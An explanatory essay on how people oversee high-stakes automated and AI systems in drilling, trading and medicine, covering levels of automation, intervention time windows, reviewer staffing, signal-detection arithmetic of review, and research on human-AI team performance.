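# Human oversight of high-stakes AI in drilling, finance and healthcare

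## What does it mean for a human to have the final say over an AI system?

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight of an AI system as supervision by at least one person, usually with the authority to influence what the system does or its effects. This describes a growing number of jobs. Software now steers oil and gas wells, places trades, scores borrowers and advises on patients, and the organisation that runs it can usually name someone who should be able to stop it. Jobs differ in how much that person can actually stop and how late they can still do so.

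Software on a drilling rig may steer the bit along a planned path about three kilometres down while a driller watches from the control cabin. He can halt the drilling at any time, but he cannot undo the hole already cut. If the bit left the oil-bearing layer fifteen metres ago and the sensors behind it have only just passed that point, he can either steer back or seal off that stretch and drill it again.

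A trader supervising an algorithm that buys and sells shares can switch it off and cancel its unfilled orders. Completed trades generally stand, so to get rid of an unwanted position she has to trade the other way at the current market price. A fast algorithm may complete hundreds of trades between the moment something looks odd and the moment she switches it off.

A doctor reading a chest scan seems to have more control over an AI system than someone overseeing one in drilling or finance. The AI has examined the image and marked nothing suspicious, but nothing happens until the doctor signs the report, and she can disagree with the AI until then. However, she can only correct an error she notices. Once she has signed and the patient has gone home, the next chance to catch a missed tumour may come months later, when symptoms bring the patient back.

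### Who has the final say

The human decision-maker is the person or body with final authority to refuse, change or stop what an AI system does. This need not be the person operating the system. A driller can stop the bit but may need the oil company's agreement before abandoning the planned path, and a trader may be allowed to pause an algorithm that only a risk committee can withdraw permanently. When the operator and the decision-maker are different people, the operator has to contact the decision-maker after noticing a problem, which delays fixing it.

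"Human sovereign" is another name for the human decision-maker, but it is not an established technical term. The terms used in the literature are human oversight, human in command and meaningful human control. A human in command decides whether to use a system at all, when, and for what. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and philosophers have since built a theory around it of who is responsible for what a machine does. Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms when they describe oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act uses "effectively", requiring that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems.

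Oversight in all of these senses requires more than watching. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve articles on automation in safety-critical industries and found that they use "oversight" in much the same way as "transparency", the property of an interface that lets operators see what a system is doing. They argue that oversight also includes the authority and ability to intervene, reverse a faulty decision and adjust the settings. Twelve articles containing the word are weak evidence about a whole field, but the distinction holds without them, since a driller with an excellent display and no way to stop the bit can only watch.

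### When the person comes in

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves, as with the report that awaits the doctor's signature. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The trader works this way, as does the driller for most of a shift.

People can also decide in advance by setting an operating envelope, the limits within which the system may act without further approval. For a trading algorithm, these might be a maximum order size and daily loss, and for a drilling system that steers the well, the sharpest bend it may make. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) notes that oversight can take place while a system is being designed, while it runs, or afterwards, when someone inspects its record. Setting an envelope is part of the design stage. Inspecting the record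 afterwards is too late to help the trade or patient in question, but it may help later ones.

Most working systems mix these arrangements. A trading firm might let an algorithm place orders up to a certain size while a trader watches, and require approval for anything larger. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore often depends on the kind of action the system is taking. The labels also don't distinguish between systems by how much of the work the machine does before a person gets involved. A doctor is in the loop whether she approves a finished diagnosis or makes the diagnosis herself from an image the machine has sharpened.

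### Levels of automation

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. This definition does not require machine learning. Engineers developed much of the theory of oversight before today's AI, for undersea vehicles, cockpits and power stations. Their work provides evidence about people responsible for a process that they cannot see or that runs too fast for them to follow, and it applies to AI to the extent that AI puts people in the same position.

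The best-known scale for dividing control between a person and a computer comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed ways to operate a remote underwater vehicle and its mechanical arms. At the first of the scale's ten levels, the person does the whole job. At the fifth, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth, it selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it. At the seventh, it acts and then reports what it did. At the tenth, it determines both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

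Between the fifth level and the sixth, the person moves from being in the loop to being on the loop. Doing nothing blocks the action at level five but allows it at level six. A report stays unsigned while the doctor is away from her screen, whereas a trading algorithm keeps trading while the trader is away.

A single number still hides which part of the job the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a greater or lesser extent. Applied to the driller, the trader and the doctor, the split looks like this:

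| Function | Self-steering well | Trading algorithm | AI reading of a scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors near the bit measure its direction and the surrounding rock | Data feeds deliver prices and orders | The scanner produces the image |
| Analysing it | Software estimates where the bit lies relative to the target layer | The algorithm forecasts the next price movement | The program marks suspicious areas, or none |
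| Choosing | Software selects a steering correction | The algorithm selects the size, price and timing of an order | The doctor settles on a diagnosis and a treatment |
| Acting | The steering tool bends the path | The algorithm sends the order | Staff treat the patient or send them home |

In drilling and trading, machines perform all four functions and the person can only interrupt. In the clinic, the doctor still makes the decision, but she does so with a program's analysis in front of her. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. The doctor, who once only had to search the image, now also has to judge a program's search, which is a different skill.

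In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning, who run simulator studies with operators of complex plants, dispute the belief that the level of automation predicts people's performance, perceived workload and understanding. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments had supported that belief, but only four of the experiments used participants other than students. To those four, Jamieson and Skraaning added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, and they examined how the degree of automation related to performance of the main task in normal operation. Three of the five experiments showed no correlation, one showed a strong negative correlation and one showed a perfect positive correlation.

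They also report how practitioners responded to the idea. Several airlines began with rigid definitions of levels but gave them up, because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features separately and in different combinations, so a cockpit has no single level. Drilling engineers came to a similar view. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield services company Schlumberger, said that the society's drilling automation group had been discussing the concept for five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found it useful, and no one said yes. When Jamieson checked that he had understood correctly, Chapman answered that the concept was an abstraction not "fit for purpose" in designing drilling automation.

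David Kaber, to whom Jamieson and Skraaning were replying, had defended the levels as handy and as the best his field could offer designers until somebody found a replacement. That is a weak defence of a tool for prediction. Five experiments with such scattered results cannot show that the level of automation has no effect, but they give a rig designer no basis for choosing one. The scheme works better as a description of who does what, especially in the version with four functions. Somebody who wants to know where a person can step in needs to know which function the machine is performing at that moment and whether it stops if the person says nothing. They do not need a forecast of that person's performance.

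### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person can be at the right point in the process and still provide no useful oversight. Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and conclude that people oversee a system effectively only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The power needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions committee can disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to work, such as a broken stop button, a "pseudo-option". In trading, a person can lack causal power even when the button works. If the algorithm completes its orders before the first alert reaches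 the trader's screen, she has no power over those orders, though she can still prevent further losses.

To have epistemic access, a person must know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know an action that would reduce it. They do not need perfect knowledge. Suppose a hospital program gives a patient a low risk score because the latest blood test has not yet reached the database, and the screen shows the score but not the values used to calculate it. The doctor is free to overrule the score, but she has no reason to because she cannot see that the test result is missing.

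Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and then follow through. Exhaustion and boredom can both destroy it. Sterz and colleagues imagine somebody who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. A driller ten hours into a night shift, with nothing to correct since it began, is in much the same state, and telling him to be more careful will not help much. Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, a quick reaction can still show self-control. They count a worker who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague, as having made a real decision.

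The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the person wants to reduce the risk and gives other legitimate interests their due weight. A loan officer whose bonus grows with the number of loans may know that a credit model has misjudged an applicant and still let the loan go ahead. Accountability does not always help. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override (a human decision that replaces or cancels the system's output) may leave a bad output alone to avoid explaining themselves.

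In their account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, hence the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". It follows that a person who lacks the power or the knowledge is not responsible, even if an organisation has put their name on a form. An experiment with a simulated oversight task fits this view. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. These feelings cannot settle who is responsible, but they suggest a problem with the trend that Saghafian and colleagues describe, in which the operator remains responsible for the consequences while doing less of the work and understanding less of it.

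The four conditions are a conceptual proposal and don't set a threshold for effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, since different settings call for different amounts of knowledge and power. This makes the conditions better for finding faults than for certifying that there are none. A person who clearly fails one condition cannot do the job, but a reviewer who seems to meet all four may still miss half the errors.

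### Review on paper

Two concepts from psychology, situation awareness and automation bias, help explain how a capable person can miss problems. Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The FAA's standard warns that operators cannot sustain it passively and need an active part in the work. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Sterz and colleagues consider it especially likely with systems that perform well, because it is rational for people using them to turn their attention elsewhere.

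A nominal review is a review step that exists on paper but cannot change, or hardly ever changes, the outcome. It is easy to show that a review cannot change the outcome if, for instance, the letter to the patient goes out before the reviewer opens the file. A low override rate, by itself, is little evidence that a review is nominal. If a program is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who overrides it in 1% of cases may be catching every error, or may be missing them all and overruling correct outputs. Finding out which requires checking the individual cases.

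A task set by Faas and colleagues shows how a sincere review can drift in this direction. In four workshops, they asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests, and told them that university regulations required a human to do so. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than fifteen seconds per answer. Many went through the tests one at a time, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer where they had learned that the AI was weak. A university with such a rule would have a human review on record whether or not the reviewer had found any wrong marks.

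## How much time does a person need to intervene?

A person can prevent harm only if their response time is shorter than the intervention window, which runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the last moment at which action still prevents the harm. Response time is the time a person needs to notice the sign, understand it, decide what to do and do it, plus the time the action needs to take effect.

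notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < intervention window

Suppose the pressure in a well starts to rise and will crack the surrounding rock in four minutes. The driller notices after a minute, spends a minute and a half working out the cause, takes half a minute to decide and 15 seconds to slow the pumps, and the pressure needs another half-minute to fall. The whole process takes three minutes and 45 seconds, leaving 15 seconds to spare. Even if his judgement is good, he will be too late if he has to phone the oil company first.

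A problem may begin long before anyone can detect it. If a drill bit advances thirty metres an hour and the sensors sit fifteen metres behind it, the driller learns half an hour late that the bit has left the oil-bearing layer. A slow data link, such as one to drilling software in the cloud, leaves even less time to intervene.

Sometimes a person has almost no time to intervene. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars that steer themselves and prompt the driver to take over when they reach their limits. In the tests where the cars drifted out of their lane, one warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving it and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who relied on that warning would have little chance of responding in time.

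### Taking over from a self-driving car

Much of the measured evidence on response times comes from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured take-over time from the car's request, or from a critical event on the road, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 group averages in these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

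Part of that spread reflects how much time the drivers had. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, and in experiments comparing long and short deadlines, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds more with the long deadline. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people use the spare time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. Holding a device such as a phone added a similar delay of 1.33 seconds without helping drivers prepare.

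The average response time is a poor guide to how much time people need to intervene. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have seven seconds to take over, and 950 take three seconds while 50 take twelve. The average is about three and a half seconds, half the time available, yet 50 drivers respond too late. Real take-over times are similarly skewed, with most drivers responding quickly and a few taking much longer. Zhang and colleagues point out that collision risk depends on these outliers rather than the mean.

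Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take control of an automated car during ordinary motorway driving, with no emergency. Sometimes the drivers were reading a newspaper when asked. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the simulated 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 in the longer. Drivers took longer when they were reading, and their times varied more.

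Nobody was hurrying these drivers, so the 25.7-second figure is little evidence of how long people take in an emergency. But the experiment also made the job easier than real supervision, because requests came every 30 to 45 seconds and drivers had no time to forget that one might come. A driller may go a whole shift without having to step in. The studies that Zhang and colleagues combined have similar weaknesses. Nearly all of them used simulators, and the averages left out drivers who never responded, which makes people look faster than they are.

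*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how much warning a car should give before the driver has to take over. It proposes that the car predict the driver's take-over time and add a buffer. In the experiments it compares, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended warning was six seconds longer. Even this may be too short, because in eight of the eleven experiments it lists, the researchers recommended a warning at least as long as the longest they had tried. They had therefore not found the point where extra time stops helping. That point exists, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

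A prompt response also takes time to work. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) analysed real-road recordings of drivers taking over from systems that control speed and steering under their supervision. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the time until the two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The drivers did not necessarily make things worse, because the gap was already shrinking, but a designer who counts only the time until the driver touches the brake will underestimate how long an intervention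 takes.

### Alarms and unfamiliar situations

A control-room operator who hears an alarm may know only that a pressure is too high and has to find out why before choosing a remedy, whereas a driver who hears a take-over request already knows what to do. In *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, Johnsen and Park (2025) put the time needed for an unexpected situation at two to ten minutes. Their paper draws on oil and gas, shipping and aviation.

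The ten-minute figure comes from EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm design by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. Its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, was published in 2024. Johnsen and Park interpret the guide to mean that an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, which leaves ten minutes for each.

Other summaries of the guide make that reading doubtful. A briefing note from HPOG, an oil and gas group concerned with human performance, gives the recommended average as one alarm every ten minutes, the same six an hour. But that average covers alarms of every priority, and the note puts only 5% of them in the highest class. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, quotes an example from EEMUA 191 in which the operator needs one minute per alarm. Ten minutes looks more like the gap between alarms that lets an operator keep up than the time needed to handle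 one.

Johnsen and Park base the fast end of their range on US Airways Flight 1549. On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived. Investigators could time to the second how skilled people dealt with a problem they had never met, although automation did not cause this emergency. Johnsen and Park say the pilots took two minutes to decide what to do, which they regard as an exceptional minimum for decisions under duress.

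The timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (2010) broadly supports them, though the two minutes covers only the choice of where to land. The captain switched on the ignition to restart the engines about eight seconds after the birds hit, and called for the emergency checklist nine seconds later. Just under a minute after the strike, he told the controller that they might end up in the Hudson. He still asked about other airports after that, and ruled out the last one about two minutes and ten seconds after the strike. The aircraft reached the water roughly three and a half minutes after the strike.

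Each option was available for a different length of time. The investigators had pilots fly the return in a simulator, and eight of fifteen attempts succeeded when the pilot turned towards an airport immediately. A real crew could not have turned that soon because they would first have had to realise what had happened, so the investigators also ran one attempt with a 35-second delay, which failed. One attempt is weak evidence, especially as seven of the immediate ones failed too. Still, the crew may well have lost the chance to reach a runway while they were working out whether they could.

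The flight also helps explain why trained responses to familiar alarms are faster than diagnosis of a new situation. The first officer had just completed his training, so he recognised at once that this failure called for the printed checklist, and he found the page promptly. But Airbus had designed the checklist for engine failures above 20,000 feet, and this aircraft peaked at about 3,060. It gave 300 knots as the best speed for restarting the engines, but the aircraft never exceeded 214. The pilots had no time to begin the part about landing without power.

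A person responding to a familiar alarm has already done most of the understanding and deciding in training, and only has to recognise the case and act. In a new situation, they have to understand and decide on the spot, and may first have to discover that the prepared answer does not fit. Practice helps even in a simple task, and in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers took over about one second faster the second time. There is no reason to expect the same gain in a situation they had not rehearsed.

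### When one person has many cases

Problems arrive together when a plant is in trouble, but the figure of two to ten minutes per problem assumes that they arrive one at a time. HPOG compares EEMUA's recommended peak of ten alarms in ten minutes with an actual peak of 220 in oil and gas. At one minute each, 220 alarms would take an operator three hours and 40 minutes. According to OE Digital's *Cause for alarm*, an undated trade article, operators in such a flood acknowledge alarms without looking at them. Lloyd's Register analysed 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships and also found too many alarms during upsets, along with an overwhelming number that had little operational value.

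The same arithmetic applies to people who review an AI system's decisions:

reviewers needed = (cases per hour × minutes per case) ÷ (60 × share of time available for reviewing)

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions an hour and sends 10% of them to review. Each review takes two minutes, and reviewers spend 70% of their working time on reviews and the rest on breaks, record-keeping and questions from colleagues. The 70% is an assumption that each organisation would have to replace with its own measurement. The 100 cases need 200 minutes of review every hour. Each reviewer has 42 minutes an hour for reviews, so the organisation needs 4.8 reviewers, which rounds up to five.

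Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions an hour and the organisation using it sends 100 of them to human review. A single reviewer with about 42 minutes of review time per hour has 25 seconds per case. If she takes two minutes instead, she completes 21 cases an hour, and more than 600 are waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift. Hiring four more reviewers would prevent this backlog but costs money, whereas approving cases in 25 seconds adds no expense to the accounts. The other 900 decisions an hour get no human review in either case, so how the organisation picks the 100 matters a great deal.

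Five reviewers are only just enough for the average workload, so queues form when cases arrive in bunches or take much longer than two minutes. In a standard queueing model, with random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, a case waits between ten and eleven minutes on average before one of the five reviewers opens it. A sixth reviewer cuts the wait to just over one minute. This wait is part of the response time, so five reviewers may be enough for loan applications that need an answer within days, but far too few for payments that leave the bank in five minutes.

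### Matching the intervention to the window

When there is too little time for a person to respond, people can still influence the outcome beforehand by setting limits or choosing the conditions under which the system stops itself. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, for example, cites research in which drivers could hardly regain stable control in certain situations. The researchers recommended that the car stop automatically without asking the driver to take over.

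An automatic stop helps most when the process has a safe state, a condition in which operators can hold it while they work out what is wrong. Stopping there can give them minutes or hours to intervene instead of seconds. Some processes have no safe state. After a trading algorithm cancels its orders, the firm still holds shares whose price may fall, and an aircraft that has lost all engine power cannot hold its altitude while the crew looks for the fault.

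A human on the loop can veto a system's actions live when there are several minutes to intervene. By Johnsen and Park's figures, two minutes is tight for an unfamiliar situation. When there are hours or days, a person can review each case if there are enough reviewers. Otherwise, a loan officer may have a week to answer an applicant but only 25 seconds to read the file. A later audit can uncover a pattern of errors that wouldn't be visible in any single file.

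The time scales below are rough orders of magnitude. One business can appear in several rows. For example, a trading firm's algorithm sends an order in microseconds, but the firm may take days to decide whether to keep using the algorithm.

| Time available | Example | Intervention that fits | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microseconds to milliseconds | A trading algorithm sends an order | Preset limit | Sets the maximum order size and price range before trading starts |
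| Seconds | Pressure in a well jumps while software runs the pumps | Automatic stop | Chooses the trigger beforehand and looks for the cause once the pumps have stopped |
| Minutes | Drilling software steers the bit towards the edge of the target layer | Live veto | Watches the path and halts or corrects the bit |
| Hours | A program warns that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Case review | Examines the patient and decides on treatment |
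| Days or longer | A model recommends refusing a loan or drilling an exploration well | Case review | Checks the evidence before the bank replies or the company commits the money |
| After the outcome | A lender compares its model's past decisions with what borrowers went on to repay | Later audit | Corrects or withdraws the model for future cases |

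## What must a person know for their review to improve the decision?

A reviewer can improve on an AI system's decisions only if she can tell its wrong outputs from its right ones. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A reviewer who approves everything has no impact. If she instead overturns a random tenth of the outputs, she corrects about a tenth of the errors but spoils about a tenth of the correct outputs. Correct outputs usually far outnumber errors, so she usually makes decisions worse overall, however much time she has.

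### Errors caught and errors added

In signal detection theory, psychologists use two rates to describe how well a person picks out a signal from noise. When the signal is an error by the system, the hit rate is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she overturns.

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 200 errors and 9,800 correct outputs. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and overturns 3% of the correct outputs. She corrects 120 errors but adds 294 new ones, so the total rises from 200 to 374. Only 120 of her 414 overrides are right, even though she catches most of the errors and approves 97% of the correct outputs.

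The example covers only yes-or-no decisions, where overturning a wrong answer always gives the right one. A doctor who rejects a wrong dose may choose another wrong dose, so the result could be worse.

Review reduces the total cost of errors if

hit rate × error rate × cost of a missed error > false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate) × cost of a wrongful override

If a missed error and a wrongful override are equally harmful, review helps only when the false-alarm rate is below 0.60 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.2%. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, review helps only if a missed error is more than 294 ÷ 120 = 2.45 times as harmful as a wrongful override. This may well be true when the error is a missed tumour and the wrongful override is an unnecessary second scan.

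The more accurate the system, the harder it is for the same reviewer to help:

| System's error rate | Errors caught in 10,000 cases at a 60% hit rate | Highest tolerable false-alarm rate if costs are equal | Cost of a missed error, in wrongful overrides, at which a 3% false-alarm rate breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 6.7% | 0.45 |
| 2% | 120 | 1.2% | 2.45 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 0.3% | 9.95 |

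The reviewer's time costs money too. Suppose a missed error costs $1,000, a wrongful override $200 and an hour of review $60. Correcting 120 errors saves $120,000 and the 294 wrongful overrides cost $58,800, which leaves a gain of $61,200 before paying for her time. At two minutes per case, reviewing all 10,000 cases costs $20,000, so the organisation still gains $41,200. At seven minutes, it costs $70,000, so the organisation loses $8,800 unless the extra time makes her more accurate.

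*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates two reasons why a reviewer may perform badly. One is low sensitivity, which means she is poor at telling errors from correct outputs. The other is response bias, which is how readily she reports an error on given evidence. Telling her to be more careful or more trusting mainly changes the bias.

The reviewer in the example could demand stronger evidence before each override. If the evidence for wrong and right outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, as the theory usually assumes, then reducing her false alarms to 1% of correct outputs also reduces the share of errors she catches to about 42%. That leaves 213 errors, more than without her. At the threshold that leaves the fewest errors, she would catch about 45 and add 19, leaving 174. To do much better, she must distinguish wrong outputs from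 right ones more accurately, which usually requires better information. If she caught 80% of the errors and overturned only 0.5% of the correct outputs, 89 errors would remain.

To measure these rates, an organisation has to test reviewers on cases whose right answers it knows. Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with tests of real overseers in different settings, which take a lot of resources. Testing whether reviewers catch unfair outputs is harder still, because somebody must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and false alarms.

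### Evidence from outside the system

Before the reviewer looks at a case, the chance that the output is wrong is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. If a missed error and a wrongful override are equally harmful, she should overturn the output only if the evidence raises that chance above 50%. To do so, the evidence must be more than 49 times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right. A vague sense that something is off is rarely evidence that strong. If a missed error is five times as harmful as a wrongful override, she should overturn the output once the chance of error exceeds one in six, which requires evidence about ten times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right.

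Evidence this strong is hard to find in the system's own account. Suppose a loan applicant submits a forged payslip, and an AI system reads it, summarises the income as $6,000 a month and recommends approval. A reviewer who sees only the payslip and the summary could catch a misread number by comparing them. She could not catch the forgery that way, because she and the system are relying on the same document, but a call to the employer could expose it.

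*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a person who combines a system's classification with information they have gathered themselves. In this model, the person does best by accepting weaker evidence of a problem when the system raises an alarm and requiring stronger evidence when it does not. A reviewer can use this strategy only if she has information besides the system's output.

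A reviewer who never sees the AI's answer may still repeat its mistakes if she works from the same material. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. It used answers that people had given without AI advice to simulate a procedure in which a second person settles any disagreement between a first person and the AI. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person sided with the AI 53% of the time, having made the same mistake independently. The most likely reason is that some images and texts mislead both people and AI. A second opinion based on the same image is therefore less useful than it seems, and a biopsy may be more useful than another dermatologist's opinion.

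The reviewer also needs to know what information the system lacked, such as the blood test in the earlier hospital example. Knowing the system's general limits helps too. If a skin cancer program learned mostly from pictures of light skin, a dermatologist who knows this can examine patients with dark skin more closely.

An accurate measure of the system's uncertainty can show the reviewer which cases to check. Suppose the 1,000 cases in which the system is least confident contain 120 of its 200 errors. If she checks only those, and still corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 3% of the correct outputs, she removes 72 errors and adds 26. That leaves 154 errors, compared with 374 when she checks all 10,000 cases. This probably overestimates her accuracy, because cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for her. It also leaves 80 errors among the 9,000 cases that nobody checks.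 *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, reports an experiment on checking facts in AI outputs. Using the AI's confidence to combine AI and human ratings worked better than relying on either alone.

Finally, the reviewer needs to know what happens if she stops the system. A bank employee who holds a suspicious payment for an hour may cause only annoyance, but if the money is for a house purchase due to complete that afternoon, the customer may lose the house. The same evidence of fraud can therefore justify a hold in one case and not in the other. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says the feasibility of an intervention depends partly on its effort, cost and risk. It also says that overseers must be able to notice the information they have and interpret it correctly, which is harder when it arrives late or is scattered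 across several systems.

### Experiments on people working with AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test how well people and AI perform together. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

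The differences here are in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combinations outperformed the people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

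One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When it was classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. They did not test this hypothesis, but it fits the arithmetic of review, in which a reviewer's ability to tell correct AI answers from wrong ones matters more than simply having a reviewer.

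Berger and colleagues show how weakly people's reliance on an AI can depend on whether it is right. When the AI contradicted people's own answers, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They usually kept their own answers, but the small difference between the two rates is the greater problem for a reviewer, because a person who simply trusted the AI more would adopt more of its mistakes along with its correct answers. Psychologists have several explanations for why people rely on a machine too much or too little.

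The 2024 analysis covers mostly older systems, few of which generated text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the results. From 420 papers, the agents extracted 1,955 comparisons of human-AI combinations with people alone, and the combinations again did better, by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also included the AI alone. In those, the combinations did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

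The similar pattern in almost entirely different studies is good evidence that newer AI has not removed the problem. The effect sizes are less certain, because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, and experiments that measure AI alone may differ from the rest. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) also challenges the 2024 analysis, arguing that people need to learn in order to adapt how they work with an AI, and that experimenters should build such learning into their studies and test its effects. Someone who has reviewed the same system for two years may know its weaknesses far better than a participant who first used it an hour ago.

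A lower AI error rate also makes it harder for reviewers to improve decisions in practice than in Berger and colleagues' datasets, where the AI was wrong 23% of the time. At that rate, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors can overturn almost 18% of the correct outputs before she does more harm than good, if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. With a system that errs in 2% of cases, she can overturn only 1.2% of the correct outputs.

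These averages also give trivial and disastrous mistakes equal weight. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology or bail decisions, it may be worth including people who prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. In the break-even formula, the reviewer's false alarms matter less as the harm from a missed error increases.

### When explanations help

Evidence is mixed on whether explaining an AI system's output helps the reviewer. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, the gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave explanations. But that result comes from comparing different experiments, which may differ in other ways, and the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests. Across 16 experimental conditions with explanations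 and some 50,000 decisions, Berger and colleagues found that explanations did not consistently improve people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect.

Explanations can make people rely on an AI more without improving their decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who received explanations written by a language model followed its predictions more often, but they were no more accurate on average and no better at judging how confident to be. Participants who saw only the prediction already relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive.

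The content of an explanation seems to matter. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites another experiment in which seeing the model's answer made people over-rely on it for low-confidence items, where human input was most needed. An organisation that sends its least certain cases to a reviewer may therefore lose much of the benefit if it shows her the AI's verdict first.

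*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which causal explanations helped participants recognise that an AI was unreliable when it was wrong. But when the decision was right and the explanation was flawed, most participants tried to make sense of the explanation instead of doubting the decision.

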